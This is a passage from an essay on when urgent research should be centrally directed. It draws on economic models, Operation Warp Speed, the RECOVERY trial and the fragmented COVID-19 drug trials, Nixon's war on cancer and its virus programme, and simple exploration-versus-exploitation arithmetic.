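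Time plays no part in this model, so it does not contradict Bolton and Farrell about urgency. It does contradict the more common claim that a task needs a central authority because its parts must fit together. How much the parties care about each other's success also matters. Alonso and colleagues mention General Motors, which before 1918 paid its division managers a share of their own divisions' profits. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, set up committees in which engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while the divisions kept their authority. He also introduced bonuses that depended on the whole company's profits, and he thought the bonuses did almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation work.

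War probably has a similar effect to Sloan's bonuses. Scientists whose friends are in danger care less about which laboratory gets the credit, so they can be more honest with each other at meetings like the Sunday Soviets or the Los Alamos colloquium. The emergency that seems to call for direction may therefore also make autonomy work better than in peacetime. The case for central direction is stronger when people are racing each other for a prize or a market.

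### If there is a hierarchy

Bolton and Farrell compare having a centre with having none. Most real organisations have a centre and must decide how many levels to put beneath it. Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, asks how the number of levels should change when speed becomes more important.

Managers in his model divide up a task and spend time coordinating the people below them, which reduces duplication. People at the same level work at the same time, but each level has to wait for the one above. In a made-up example, 81 people do the work and each manager needs a week to plan and brief the level below. If each manager has three subordinates, there are four levels of managers, and the work starts after four weeks. If each has nine, there are two levels, and the work starts after two weeks, but managers coordinate their subordinates less closely, so more of the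 work is duplicated.

In an earlier model, greater urgency always leads to taller hierarchies, because more levels let more people work in parallel. Patacconi shows that the opposite can happen if the main reason for delegating is that specialists work more efficiently. In that case, an organisation that mostly wants to save on wages builds more levels than the fastest organisation would have, so when work becomes more urgent it removes some of them and gives each manager more subordinates. He also finds that when only speed matters, managers at every level should typically spend the same amount of time coordinating, so that those at the top don't become a bottleneck. This means leaving more decisions about how to organise the work to junior managers.

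His example is Boeing, which cut the first phase of product development from four years for the 727 to four months for the 747. It coped by assigning more people to liaison roles and task forces that dealt directly with each other, though its functional departments remained dominant.

Patacconi assumes that everyone shares the organisation's aims, so his model leaves out the exaggeration that Alonso and colleagues worry about. He also assumes that someone at the top has a task to hand out. His result therefore concerns how to direct, and is consistent with Bolton and Farrell's view that somebody should. An urgent programme can have a strong centre that sets the goal and few people between it and the laboratories, which is roughly how the OSRD worked. Patacconi's result counts against urgent programmes that add layers of supervision because the stakes are high.

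### If there are many laboratories

The last reply, from Bolton and Farrell themselves, is that with a very large number of firms, each can predict how many will enter and does not need to know which ones. The guessing problem arises with two firms because each has to guess what one particular rival will do.

For this case they replace the single job with an opportunity that becomes less rewarding as more firms take it up. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the firms' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each entrant's reward is 1 minus the fraction of firms that enter. If every firm with a cost below 0.5 enters, half of all firms enter and the reward is 0.5, which exceeds the cost for exactly the firms that enter. They all do so in the first period, and none regrets it later. As the number of firms grows, coordination problems disappear, and so does the planner's advantage,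 even when the problem is urgent.

The result holds only if everyone knows how costs are distributed and knows that everyone else knows. Kitcher's chemists similarly know the odds for each method and can see how many colleagues are working on it. A mature field with regular conferences may come close to meeting these conditions. In a new or secret field, researchers cannot tell how many others are able to work on a problem, let alone how many are about to start. When Frisch and Peierls calculated the critical size in 1940, they could not know how many other groups, if any, had done the same.

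## COVID-19 vaccines and drug trials

In 2020 the US government ran a closely managed programme for COVID-19 vaccines and left most drug trials to whichever hospitals and universities wanted to run them. Both efforts were against the same virus in the same months, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of direction than anything in the wartime record. The comparison is still imperfect because vaccine trials recruit healthy volunteers, who were plentiful, while drug trials need people who are ill. Researchers also had a better idea of what a vaccine should target than of which drugs might work.

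### Operation Warp Speed

On 9 February 2020, three weeks after the first confirmed American case, the White House adviser Peter Navarro called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines with "multiple shots on goal", as Gross and Sampat (2021) recount in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*. In May the government set up Operation Warp Speed, which brought together health agencies, the military and drug firms. It chose vaccines that seemed likely to reach trials by the end of the year and that firms could make quickly in bulk. It backed eight vaccines, six of which it announced.

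| Type of vaccine | What the injection contains | Candidates | US position in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein | Moderna; Pfizer/BioNTech | Both in use |
| Viral vector | A harmless virus carrying the gene for the protein | AstraZeneca; Johnson & Johnson | Johnson & Johnson in use; AstraZeneca in late trials |
| Protein | The protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | Novavax; Sanofi/GSK | Novavax in late trials; Sanofi/GSK still in development |

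All six candidates targeted the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and antibodies work best against the shape it has beforehand. Before the pandemic, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities had worked on MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. They found that changing two of the spike's building blocks holds it in the earlier shape. Five of the six used a spike stabilised in this way, and AstraZeneca's used the natural one.

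The vaccine technology was also older than the pandemic, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine before Warp Speed existed. Moderna and BioNTech were already working on mRNA vaccines and could swap in the new virus's sequence, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, Moderna and the NIH had settled the design of their vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received it 63 days after that.

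The six candidates were therefore less independent than they appear in the table. If the spike had been a poor target, they would all have failed. The portfolio protected mainly against failures in delivering the protein to the body or making the vaccine in bulk. This was sensible because earlier work had already given good reasons to trust the target.

### Factories before results

A firm normally tests a vaccine for safety in a few people, finds the right dose, and runs a large trial to see whether it prevents disease before paying for mass production. Warp Speed helped firms overlap the trial stages and paid for factories and doses before the results were in. Firms did not skip any stage, as *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* points out, so the extra risk was mostly financial. If a vaccine failed, the government would have paid for a factory it did not need.

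Groves took the same gamble with the uranium plants, but Warp Speed had a better way to find out whether its product worked. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* describes how Warp Speed set strict criteria for large randomised trials before firms ran them. With those criteria, people who disagreed about mRNA could still agree on whether a trial had succeeded. Warp Speed also aimed for tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and as many as 300 million by mid-2021.

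Warp Speed made decisions quickly. According to *Maintaining Warp Speed*, each product had a leader who could move it to the next stage and release the money. Industry leaders preferred this to the fragmented system it replaced, though they were among those receiving the money. In Bolton and Farrell's model, a planner that takes too long to act loses its advantage, and Warp Speed seems to have avoided such delays.

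The programme was expensive by the standards of medical research. By April 2021 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the small agency that handled most of its money, had signed COVID-19 contracts worth $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. But Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021, or about $24 billion a day if spread evenly over the 22 months from March 2020. Even if vaccines could prevent only a tenth of that loss, getting them eleven days sooner would have covered the cost of the contracts. Some economists argued that the government should have backed more candidates, which follows from Nelson's arithmetic when delay costs this much.

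The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine in December 2020. The previous record for developing one was four years.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to Warp Speed, because one of the first two successful vaccines, Pfizer's, took no development money from it. The government paid other firms for research and trials, which economists call "push" funding. Its contract with Pfizer was only "pull" funding, an agreement to buy doses if the vaccine worked. Pfizer's partner BioNTech did have development money from the German government, but a large firm with cash and a promising technology apparently needed little from the US government except a buyer. Smaller firms such as Moderna and Novavax would have found it harder to pay for huge trials and new factories themselves.

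The purchase contracts also eased the worry that had troubled the penicillin makers, since a firm with a promised sale has less to fear from a rival technology. But the government made these promises to particular firms, so it still had to choose which ones to back, whereas a prize open to anyone would have avoided that choice.

### Five per cent of trial arms

The central effort on drugs was much weaker. Janet Woodcock, who led Warp Speed's drug team and then became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a workshop in January 2021 that American researchers had started more than 500 small trials of COVID-19 treatments. Many did not assign patients to treatments at random, so nobody could tell whether differences came from the drug or from the kind of patient who received it. She estimated that only about 5 per cent of trial arms (groups of patients receiving a particular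 treatment) were large enough to produce useful evidence, according to the workshop's proceedings, the National Academies' *Opportunities for Transformation* (2022). The figure comes from a count she published with Kevin Bugin in 2021. Endpoints News' *Research revamp* describes the 5 per cent as the share that were both randomised and large enough.

Suppose that 20 per cent of hospital patients die with ordinary care, and a drug cuts this to 15 per cent, saving one patient in every twenty treated. In a small trial, chance can easily produce or hide a difference of that size. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, which covers trials registered by 3 April 2020, calculates that a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this benefit. The typical randomised trial in the review had a planned enrolment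 of 134 per group, which gives it about a 20 per cent chance.

Seven trials of that size would use more patients than the single trial that could answer the question. In principle, researchers could pool the results afterwards, but only if the trials randomised their patients, measured similar things and published their findings. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* criticises many trials for not using death or length of hospital stay as outcomes, and argues that trials needed a common definition of the disease.

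Duplication did more damage in COVID-19 drug trials than in Bolton and Farrell's model, where it wastes money but the job still gets done. Trials of the same drug compete for the same patients, so together they can prevent any of them from finishing. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), the summary of a workshop held at the FDA's request, reports that this happened in the United States, where, with some exceptions, earlier trials had used up the available patients and hospital staff by the time larger and better ones were ready.

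Researchers listed their trials in public registries, where anyone could see how many others were testing the same drug. They kept registering trials of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine even after a large British trial found no benefit. In Bolton and Farrell's model, large numbers make the coordination problem disappear, but they did not here. A doctor with her own patients may have had good reason to start a small trial, since leading one brings more credit than contributing thirty patients to somebody else's. Keeping those patients out of the other trial mostly harmed other people.

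In CenterWatch's *Woodcock* (2021), Woodcock calls the failure "simply the expected outcome of the system that we have". She was not neutral, since she was arguing for a government-supported network of trial sites and had run part of the federal effort herself. But the two independent reviews of early trials also found that many were too small, and one of them found duplication.

### RECOVERY

Oxford researchers started the British trial, RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy), in March 2020. A computer randomly assigned hospital patients who agreed to take part to receive either the usual care alone or the usual care plus a drug. Doctors and patients knew which drug it was, but this mattered less because the main outcome was death. *The RECOVERY trial platform* lists four treatments tested at the start: a combination of HIV drugs, the steroid dexamethasone, the antibiotic azithromycin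 and hydroxychloroquine. The researchers could drop treatments that had been tested enough and add new ones without restarting the trial.

Such a platform needs fewer patients because several drugs share one comparison group. With 906 patients per group, testing four drugs in separate trials would take eight groups, or 7,248 patients, while a single trial would take five groups, or 4,530.

On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen, as Wise and Coombes recount in *Covid-19*. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. It would have been difficult to detect the benefit in a small trial, let alone the differences between these groups. RECOVERY enrolled almost 40,000 people at more than 180 sites in 14 months, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Treatments for COVID-19*.

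Dexamethasone was old, cheap and widely available, so no firm had much reason to pay for a large trial of it. A public effort found a better use for this existing drug, as one had for atabrine during the war.

The RECOVERY trial is evidence for coordination, but its researchers, rather than the government, chose the question and the method. *RECOVERY Trial*, Oxford's case study for REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits the design, including the decision to test dexamethasone, to the university's researchers' earlier work on epidemics and their trials in Wuhan. Universities write these case studies to win funding, though there is no obvious reason to doubt this part. Hospitals then followed one protocol instead of choosing their own methods, which was easier because nearly all of them belonged to the same National Health Service. The OSRD had left methods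 to its contractors, but doctors can compare drugs reliably only if they test them in the same way.

Combining trials did not guarantee success. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* examined 16 trials that used a common protocol for several treatments and found that RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP worked unusually well. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, written from BARDA's point of view, says the agency's most successful approach was instead to work directly with a drug's developer. Regeneron began its main trial of an antibody treatment in June 2020, had results by September and received emergency authorisation in November. That approach suits a new product with an owner who wants to sell it, but it would not have shown whether dexamethasone worked.

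### Races for quick projects

Competition can also push researchers towards the wrong projects. Gross and Sampat summarise an argument by Kevin Bryan, Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall (2020) that firms in a race invest too much in partial solutions they can finish quickly, such as existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. A partial solution shrinks the market for a better one that takes longer, such as a vaccine, and so discourages firms from developing it.

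In a simplified version with made-up numbers, two firms each choose one product to develop. A vaccine costs 40 to develop and earns 80. A drug costs 10 and earns 45, but once the drug is on sale, a vaccine can earn only 35. If both firms develop the same product, they share its earnings.

| Other firm's choice | Profit from a drug | Profit from a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 12.5 | −5 |
| Vaccine | 35 | 0 |

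Each firm does better with the drug whatever the other does, so both develop it. If the earnings measure the value to society, two drugs produce a net gain of 25, while a single vaccine would produce 40. Telling the firms to hurry would not help, because each is already making the best choice for itself.

The example leaves out the value of having something early, which is large in a pandemic. Dexamethasone was also a quick project, and it saved lives while the vaccines were still in trials. Despite the race, firms still developed vaccines in 2020, perhaps because governments had promised to buy them. The argument is therefore most useful as a reason for sponsors to fund slower projects, and it is no reason to stop the quick ones.

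### Researchers who changed fields

Most of the scientists who turned to COVID-19 did so without instructions. Gross and Sampat find it striking that so much of this shift happened without specific federal policy. By April 2021 researchers had published more than 130,000 academic articles on the disease, and the NIH and the National Science Foundation had funded over 3,000 COVID-19 grants. The NIH found its usual peer review too slow, so it started by adding money to existing grants.

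*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* raises the worry that many of the new authors lacked the relevant background and worked too hastily. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence on the effects of changing subject in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They measured how far each new paper was from its author's earlier work, judging by the journals it cited, and did something similar for patents. Across millions of papers and patents, the further people moved, the less impact the new work had. This "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades and also appears in work on COVID-19.

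Impact here mostly means citations, which are a poor measure of how useful a paper was to a hospital in April 2020. People who change fields may also differ from those who stay. But the penalty appears across fields, career stages and team arrangements, so weaker researchers moving is probably not the whole explanation.

The pivot penalty applies to directed research too, since a central body that moves people to an urgent problem also moves them away from what they know. Wartime physicists who joined the Radiation Laboratory were new to radar, but most of the physics was familiar, and they worked alongside people who were learning the same things. Warp Speed largely avoided the penalty by paying firms to do what they already did. It helped that earlier funding for research on coronaviruses and mRNA, when neither was urgent, had produced the right specialists.

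### Was the American effort too narrow?

Gross and Sampat conclude that the US government concentrated too much on vaccines. The pandemic raised dozens of other research questions, such as how the virus spread, which masks worked and whether schools could reopen safely. They argue that a single organisation like the OSRD could have managed and coordinated a broader set of projects. The wartime medical committee looked for gaps and prevented duplication when it allocated patients and scarce penicillin, but as far as they know, nobody had that job during the pandemic.

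Drugs were neglected too. The Reagan-Udall Foundation says officials treated vaccines as "an end-all solution" and drugs as a bridge to them. The main public–private partnership for drug trials reasonably gave priority at first to people already in hospital, but firms with drugs that might prevent infection or treat mild illness did not know when or how to test them. A central body can also leave gaps, especially when it has decided what the main problem is.

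Gross and Sampat point out that the decentralised response to COVID-19 may simply have reflected where the expertise was. In 1940 only a handful of American universities had adequate resources for research, while by 2020 hundreds of universities and thousands of firms were doing it. The annual federal research budget was by then about 50 times the OSRD's at its peak, adjusted for inflation. They add that political divisions would have made a single programme harder to run.

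This reply is convincing about who should do the research but less so about who should coordinate it, since the drug trials went badly partly because so many institutions could start their own. An agency could have tracked the trials, pointed out gaps and asked hospitals to join a few large studies without taking over anyone's laboratory.

A modern OSRD would also have had more trouble choosing which questions to study. The original could rely on the military to say what it needed. In the pandemic, schools, care homes, factories and hospitals needed answers to different questions, and no single body represented them all.

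## The American war on cancer

When President Richard Nixon promised in 1971 to conquer cancer, scientists did not know what caused most cancers, whereas vaccine makers in 2020 had good reason to aim at the spike protein. Nixon's programme had plenty of money, a central institute to spend it and a hoped-for completion date, so it is a useful test of directed research on a problem that nobody yet understood.

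### Mary Lasker's campaign

Congress founded the National Cancer Institute (NCI) in 1937. In the 1950s the philanthropist Mary Lasker sat on its advisory council and pressed Congress to give the institute more money. In *Cancer Crusade*, Rettig (1977) names her as the person most responsible for the idea of a new national effort. In 1969 she lobbied Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas and a contact of Nixon's.

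On 9 December 1969 the Washington Post carried a full-page advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", which also ran in the New York Times, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. Its official sponsor was the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which Mary Lasker had founded. Her name did not appear on it, but she said in an oral history, Columbia University's *Mary Lasker*, that she had paid for it and arranged for an advertising agency to produce it. According to the advertisement, drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer, and the government spent 21 times as much on space research as on cancer research. It quoted Sidney Farber, who in 1948 had reported the first temporary remissions from drugs in childhood leukaemia: "We lack only the will and the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had put a man on the moon. Apollo 11 had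 landed five months earlier. The advertisement asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

That meant 1976, a date the committee took from the calendar rather than from an estimate of how long the research would take. It was not a true deadline, since a cure in 1977 would have been almost as valuable. But the work was urgent, because cancer was killing more than 300,000 Americans a year.

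In 1970 the Senate authorised a panel of consultants, whose members Lasker largely chose. Its report in December recommended a new government agency for cancer. Before Congress could act on it, Nixon used his State of the Union message of January 1971 to ask for an extra $100 million and call for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Lasker thought Nixon had largely ignored the panel. That spring the advice columnist Ann Landers took up the cause. Lasker's committee and the American Cancer Society ran advertisements in selected congressional districts that quoted her column and asked readers to telephone or wire.

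According to Rettig, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which included the NCI, and most biomedical scientists opposed the legislation. The Senate nevertheless passed one version by 79 votes to 1 and the House another by 350 to 5. Nixon signed a compromise, the National Cancer Act, on 23 December 1971. According to The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, it gave the NCI's director sweeping authority to develop a national programme and paid for 15 new research centres. Yarborough had put federal spending on cancer research at $200 million in 1970. Congress appropriated $552 million for the NCI for 1974.

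### A moon shot without Newton

The best-known objection came from Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University. Time's *The Politics of Cancer* quotes him comparing an attempt to cure cancer then to a moon landing planned by people who had never learned "Newton's laws of motion". Later accounts, including the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* and Bunk's *Richard Nixon's War on Cancer Has Lessons for Biden's New Push*, give "laws of gravity" instead. Time's wording is probably closer to what he said, since its report dates from the period.

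Spiegelman supported the search for a cause. He worked on cancer viruses himself, and in early 1971 he told Newsweek that researchers in his field were finding "central information about the nature of the cancer cell". But he argued that this information did not yet amount to laws from which anyone could design a cure, whereas engineers planning a moon landing could calculate the thrust and the trajectory before they built anything. Time's reporter drew the same contrast with the atomic bomb, writing that scientists had understood fission long before they set out to build one. "Long" is an exaggeration, since the Manhattan Project began less than four years after the discovery of fission, but by then physicists could explain how a bomb would work and estimate how much uranium it would need.

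Casadevall and Fang argue more generally in *Moonshot Science* (2016) that a moon shot can succeed only when people understand the basic science well enough for the remaining work to be engineering.

A second problem with the goal was that "conquering cancer" was not one task. In February 1971 Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* described cancer as a group of nearly 200 diseases, and H. Marvin Pollard of the University of Michigan told the magazine that they began for different reasons and needed totally different treatments. Twenty years after signing the Act, Nixon wrote in a statement reprinted by the Cancer History Project that "we now know" cancer is not a single disease, although Lasker's advertisement had mentioned about 200 types in 1969.

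Spiegelman's comparison goes too far in one respect, because people can find a treatment without knowing why it works. The NCI had been finding treatments this way since the 1950s.

### From mouse tumours to a virus plan

The NCI's first large directed programme copied the wartime drug programmes. In 1953 a Senate subcommittee cited penicillin and the malaria survey as models for a search for cancer drugs. NCI staff suspected the influence of James Shannon, who had run the clinical tests of malaria drugs and was by then a senior official at the NIH. Shannon wanted a small programme concentrated on leukaemia, but Congress funded the large one that Farber and Lasker wanted, which left scientists more freedom. Annual spending on the programme rose from $5 million in 1956 to $43.7 million in 1962.

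Laboratories tested thousands of compounds on three kinds of mouse tumour. As with the malaria programme's tests on birds, a drug that worked in the animals might not work in people. Stuart Sessoms, who ran the cancer programme, told the advisory council in 1960 that it was "fantastic" to expect three mouse tumours to predict results for dozens or hundreds of human diseases. The search still found drugs that worked against leukaemias and lymphomas. By 1971, according to Newsweek, half of children with acute leukaemia, a disease that had once killed every patient within weeks or months, were alive and well after five years. The drugs did far less against slow-growing solid tumours, which are much more common.

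The programme also changed how the NCI paid for research. Under a grant, a scientist proposes a project and other scientists judge it, whereas under a contract the institute decides what it wants done and pays someone to do it. Kenneth Endicott, who became the NCI's director in 1960, used contracts to connect the stages of drug testing. At first, panels of outside scientists helped to choose the contractors. In 1962 President Kennedy issued a directive on conflicts of interest among government advisers, which Endicott used to abolish these panels and give the decisions to his own staff.

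In 1964 he extended the system to viruses. Scientists had established that viruses caused certain leukaemias in chickens, mice and rats, and Congress provided $10 million to find out whether they also caused human leukaemia and how to prevent it. In 1968 the NCI merged this work with a similar effort on solid tumours to form the Special Virus Cancer Program.

Three officials, Carl Baker, Louis Carrese and Frank Rauscher, worked out the original plan in three weeks. They used what Baker and Carrese called the "convergence technique", adapted from methods for scheduling the production of complicated systems. They listed the programme's objectives, compared ways of reaching each one, chose priorities, and charted the projects with the people, equipment and money each would need. The plan was to find a human cancer virus, prove that it caused the disease, and then make a vaccine. Unlike a production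 schedule, the chart could not include firm completion times, because research was too uncertain. The advisory council endorsed the plan enthusiastically.

The chart showed the order of work, but it could not make the first step more likely to succeed. A hypothetical plan with four steps, each with an even chance of success, has about a 6 per cent chance overall. If the institute spent heavily on the last three steps and raised the chance of each to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 36 per cent. Spending on those steps alone could never raise it above 50 per cent, the chance that the first step succeeds. Groves could order the plutonium plants before Fermi's pile had run because physicists had good reason to expect the pile to work. Nobody had comparable evidence that viruses caused most human cancers.

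The programme grew anyway. By fiscal 1971 the NCI was spending $31.2 million a year on virus contracts, out of $78 million on all contracts. That year *Science* published a news report, *Special Virus Cancer Program: Travails of a Biological Moonshot*, which opened with the question of whether basic research can be targeted.

### The Zinder report

Scientists outside the programme, and some inside the NCI, complained about it so much that in 1973 the institute's advisory board asked a committee under Norton Zinder to review it. The committee reported in March 1974, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarises its findings.

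One objection was that too few scientists were getting too much of the money. In fiscal 1972 the NIH spent $120 million on about 2,000 virology grants, including about $58 million for studies related to cancer. The virus programme distributed $42 million through 131 contracts. (The NCI's reply, quoted by the Cancer History Project (1974), gives the same figures for fiscal 1973.) The average contract was worth about $320,000 and the average grant $60,000. The comparison is rough, because some contracts paid for animals and materials that many laboratories shared, but qualified scientists outside the programme could not always get those materials.

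The committee also described procedures "full of conflicts of interest". Most members of the working groups that reviewed contracts held contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. NCI staff wrote contracts that supported their own research. Endicott had justified taking decisions away from outside scientists by citing their conflicts of interest, but twelve years later his system had the same problem.

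Contract renewal was almost automatic, and the committee partly blamed this for the poor quality of some of the research. The OSRD also used contracts, but kept them short so that weak projects would lapse. The virus programme's administrators had more control over what people studied than the OSRD usually had, but they rarely stopped a project.

The committee connected this with the missing target. Because the targets had "become fuzzy since 1964" while the money kept growing, the programme seemed to have become "an end in itself". People running a radar project could see when a set failed, but a virus hunter who found nothing could always say the virus was hard to find. With no agreed point at which the idea would count as having failed, officials had little reason to end a contract.

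Zinder's committee wanted the programme to continue without a cut in funds. It thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it wanted to keep the shared supply of viruses, cells, animals and testing, which ordinary grant panels would never have funded. It recommended ending all the existing contracts over three years and letting anyone compete for new ones. It also recommended that more than half the members of each working group come from outside the NCI.

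### What the programme produced

The most important discovery in the field during these years began with one scientist's hunch. Cells normally copy genetic information from DNA into RNA. Some cancer viruses carry their genes as RNA, and virologists could not explain how these viruses changed cells permanently, since that would require a change in the cell's DNA. Howard Temin at the University of Wisconsin suspected for more than six years that the viruses copied their RNA into DNA, but at first his colleagues did not believe his evidence. In 1970 he and Satoshi Mizutani found the enzyme that makes the copy, now called reverse transcriptase. David Baltimore at MIT found it independently while looking for a different enzyme, and *Nature* published the two reports together.

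The virus programme had not assigned the problem to either of them, but its viruses, reagents and money supported the rush of work on the enzyme that followed, and later work on cancer genes. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues found that the gene a chicken virus uses to cause cancer has a close relative in normal cells, as *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* (2025) recounts. Research on cancer viruses had thus pointed to a way that cancer could arise without a virus, when genes already in the cell go wrong.

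In 1980 researchers identified a virus that causes a rare leukaemia, and in 1983 they found two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancers. Viruses play a part in about 12 per cent of human cancers, according to *mRNA vaccine in cancer therapy*. The planners of 1964 were right about a minority of cancers. Doctors have had a vaccine against hepatitis B, which can lead to liver cancer, since 1982 and one against papillomavirus since 2006. But the planners' programme did not deliver a vaccine, and the papillomavirus discovery came from the German virologist Harald zur Hausen.

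The war on cancer failed to meet its leaders' hopes for patients. In 1971 Rauscher, soon to be the NCI's director, told Newsweek that cutting cancer mortality by a third by 1980 and by two-thirds by 2000 were "very real" targets. The death rate was still rising in 1980 and did not start its long fall until the 1990s. Survival improved more, with about one patient in two living at least five years after diagnosis in 1971 and two in three in 2021, according to The ASCO Post. But earlier diagnosis can raise this figure even if nobody lives longer, because the five years start sooner.

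Much of the later fall in cancer deaths came from people smoking less, not from a cure or the discovery of a cancer virus. In 1970 the Senate's consultants had pointed to smoking as a cause of rising lung cancer. In November 1973 the NCI's own advisory board passed a resolution calling for publicity about cigarettes and sent it to the White House. By the following March neither the White House nor the NCI had made any statement about it, and The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution. Officials already knew of a cause of lung cancer they could act on, but it received less attention than the search for viruses.

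### Premature direction or useful mission?

Direction may have come too early. The central idea of the virus programme was wrong for most cancers, and planning could not correct it. Contracts were also slower than grants. Rauscher told the President's Cancer Panel that the NCI needed at least 12 to 14 months to fund a new lead by contract, compared with nine months by grant (*NCI Needs to Move Quicker on Funding Hot New Leads, Rauscher Says*, The Cancer Letter). In Bolton and Farrell's model, a planner that slow loses the one advantage that urgency gives it.

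The cancer programme may also have taken money from basic research. The Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria made that charge on television in 1974. According to The Cancer Letter, Benno Schmidt, who had chaired the Senate's panel and then led the President's Cancer Panel, conceded that he could not easily disprove it, since the other NIH institutes had suffered cuts. The advisory board partly agreed with the critics.

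The other reading is that the mission was worthwhile even though its plan was wrong. It led Congress to spend far more, built research centres, trained people and paid for materials that no single laboratory would have produced. A virologist's memoir, *Steve Oroszlan*, suggests that the programme was also less rigid than its charts implied. Robert Huebner, one of its leaders, generously supported work outside his direct interests. When a survey of cancer patients for one family of viruses was negative, the virologist's group switched to RNA tumour viruses, the kind in which Temin and Baltimore had found reverse transcriptase.

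The weight of the second reading depends on whether Congress would have funded the same research without the promise of a cure. It probably would have given less, since Lasker's campaign worked by telling voters that a cure was close. But people who raise money this way are later held to their promise. Two weeks before Nixon signed the Act, Schmidt was already urging scientists to proceed "without arousing false hopes", in a speech reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress*. In 1976 a report of the President's Cancer Panel, published by the National Cancer Institute, listed common complaints about the programme, including that it was raising false hopes and that disillusionment might end it and damage all of science.

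The second reading is a good argument for a public goal and a large budget, but it gives much less support to the 1964 chart. The programme's most lasting contributions came from shared materials and from scientists who followed results the planners had not predicted. The NCI could have supplied the materials and the money without deciding in advance that the research would find a human virus and then produce a vaccine.

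## How much undirected research is worth when time is short

It is mostly right that when time is short, researchers have less reason to explore and should stick to methods that already work. But it does not follow that a central body should choose the work. People who take wartime science as a model tend to treat these as one claim. Both claims matter for *undirected research*, which scientists pursue to understand something, without a practical task set by anyone else.

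### Exploring with a few periods left

Suppose a team has a known route with a 0.5 chance of success in each period, and an unknown route that has a 0.3 chance of being one that always works and otherwise never works. Trying the unknown route once shows which kind it is.

With three periods left, the known route gives 1.5 successes on average. If the team tries the unknown route first, it has a 0.3 chance of three successes. Otherwise it has lost a period and can expect one success from the other two. That averages 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, so the team should try the unknown route first. With two periods left, trying it first averages 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95, against 1.0 for the known route, so the team should take the known route.

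| Periods left | Known route only | Try the unknown route once, first | Chance of working that would justify a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 25% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.90 | 17% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 | 9% |

With *T* periods left, trying the unknown route is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 1/(*T* + 1). A team with ten periods left can reasonably try a route that will probably fail, but a team with one period left should try only a route that looks at least as good as the one it has. If the team with three periods waits until the last one to try the unknown route, it expects only 1.3 successes, because it has no time left to use what it learns.

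The example favours the known route by assuming that a failure there is bad luck and the next attempt may succeed. The plutonium gun at Los Alamos looked like a known route, but no amount of further work could have saved it. Suppose the known route, too, either always works or never does, with even odds, and the team needs only one success. With two periods left, having an unknown route to fall back on raises the team's chance of success from 50 to 65 per cent. A short horizon is a reason to explore less only if the known route is reliable.

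### Who does the exploring

Suppose that ten teams face the original two routes with two periods left, and that they share every result. If all ten stay on the known route, they expect ten successes. If one tries the unknown route and the others switch when it works, they expect 11.3, because nine other teams can use the discovery. Exploring is therefore worthwhile for the group with two periods left, though it was not for a lone team.

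But the exploring team expects only 0.95 successes, when it would have expected 1.0 by staying put, while each of the others expects 1.15. So nobody volunteers unless the discoverer gets enough credit to make up the difference, as in Kitcher's model. A central body could tell one team to go. In this case the short horizon does favour central direction, but because the central body would explore more than the free teams, which is the opposite of what people who make the wartime argument usually have in mind.

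The evidence from real cases is mixed. The bomb project's leaders paid for several routes when they could not tell which was best, whereas the cancer officials built their plan on a single idea. In 2020, doctors who were free to choose their own trials kept testing hydroxychloroquine.

Researchers who choose their own projects can also all adopt the same approach because they talk to each other so much. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations of scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, based on their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody collects more evidence about it, so they never find out if they were wrong. Zollman found that communities in which everyone saw every result settled on a method sooner,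 but communities with fewer links chose the better method more often.

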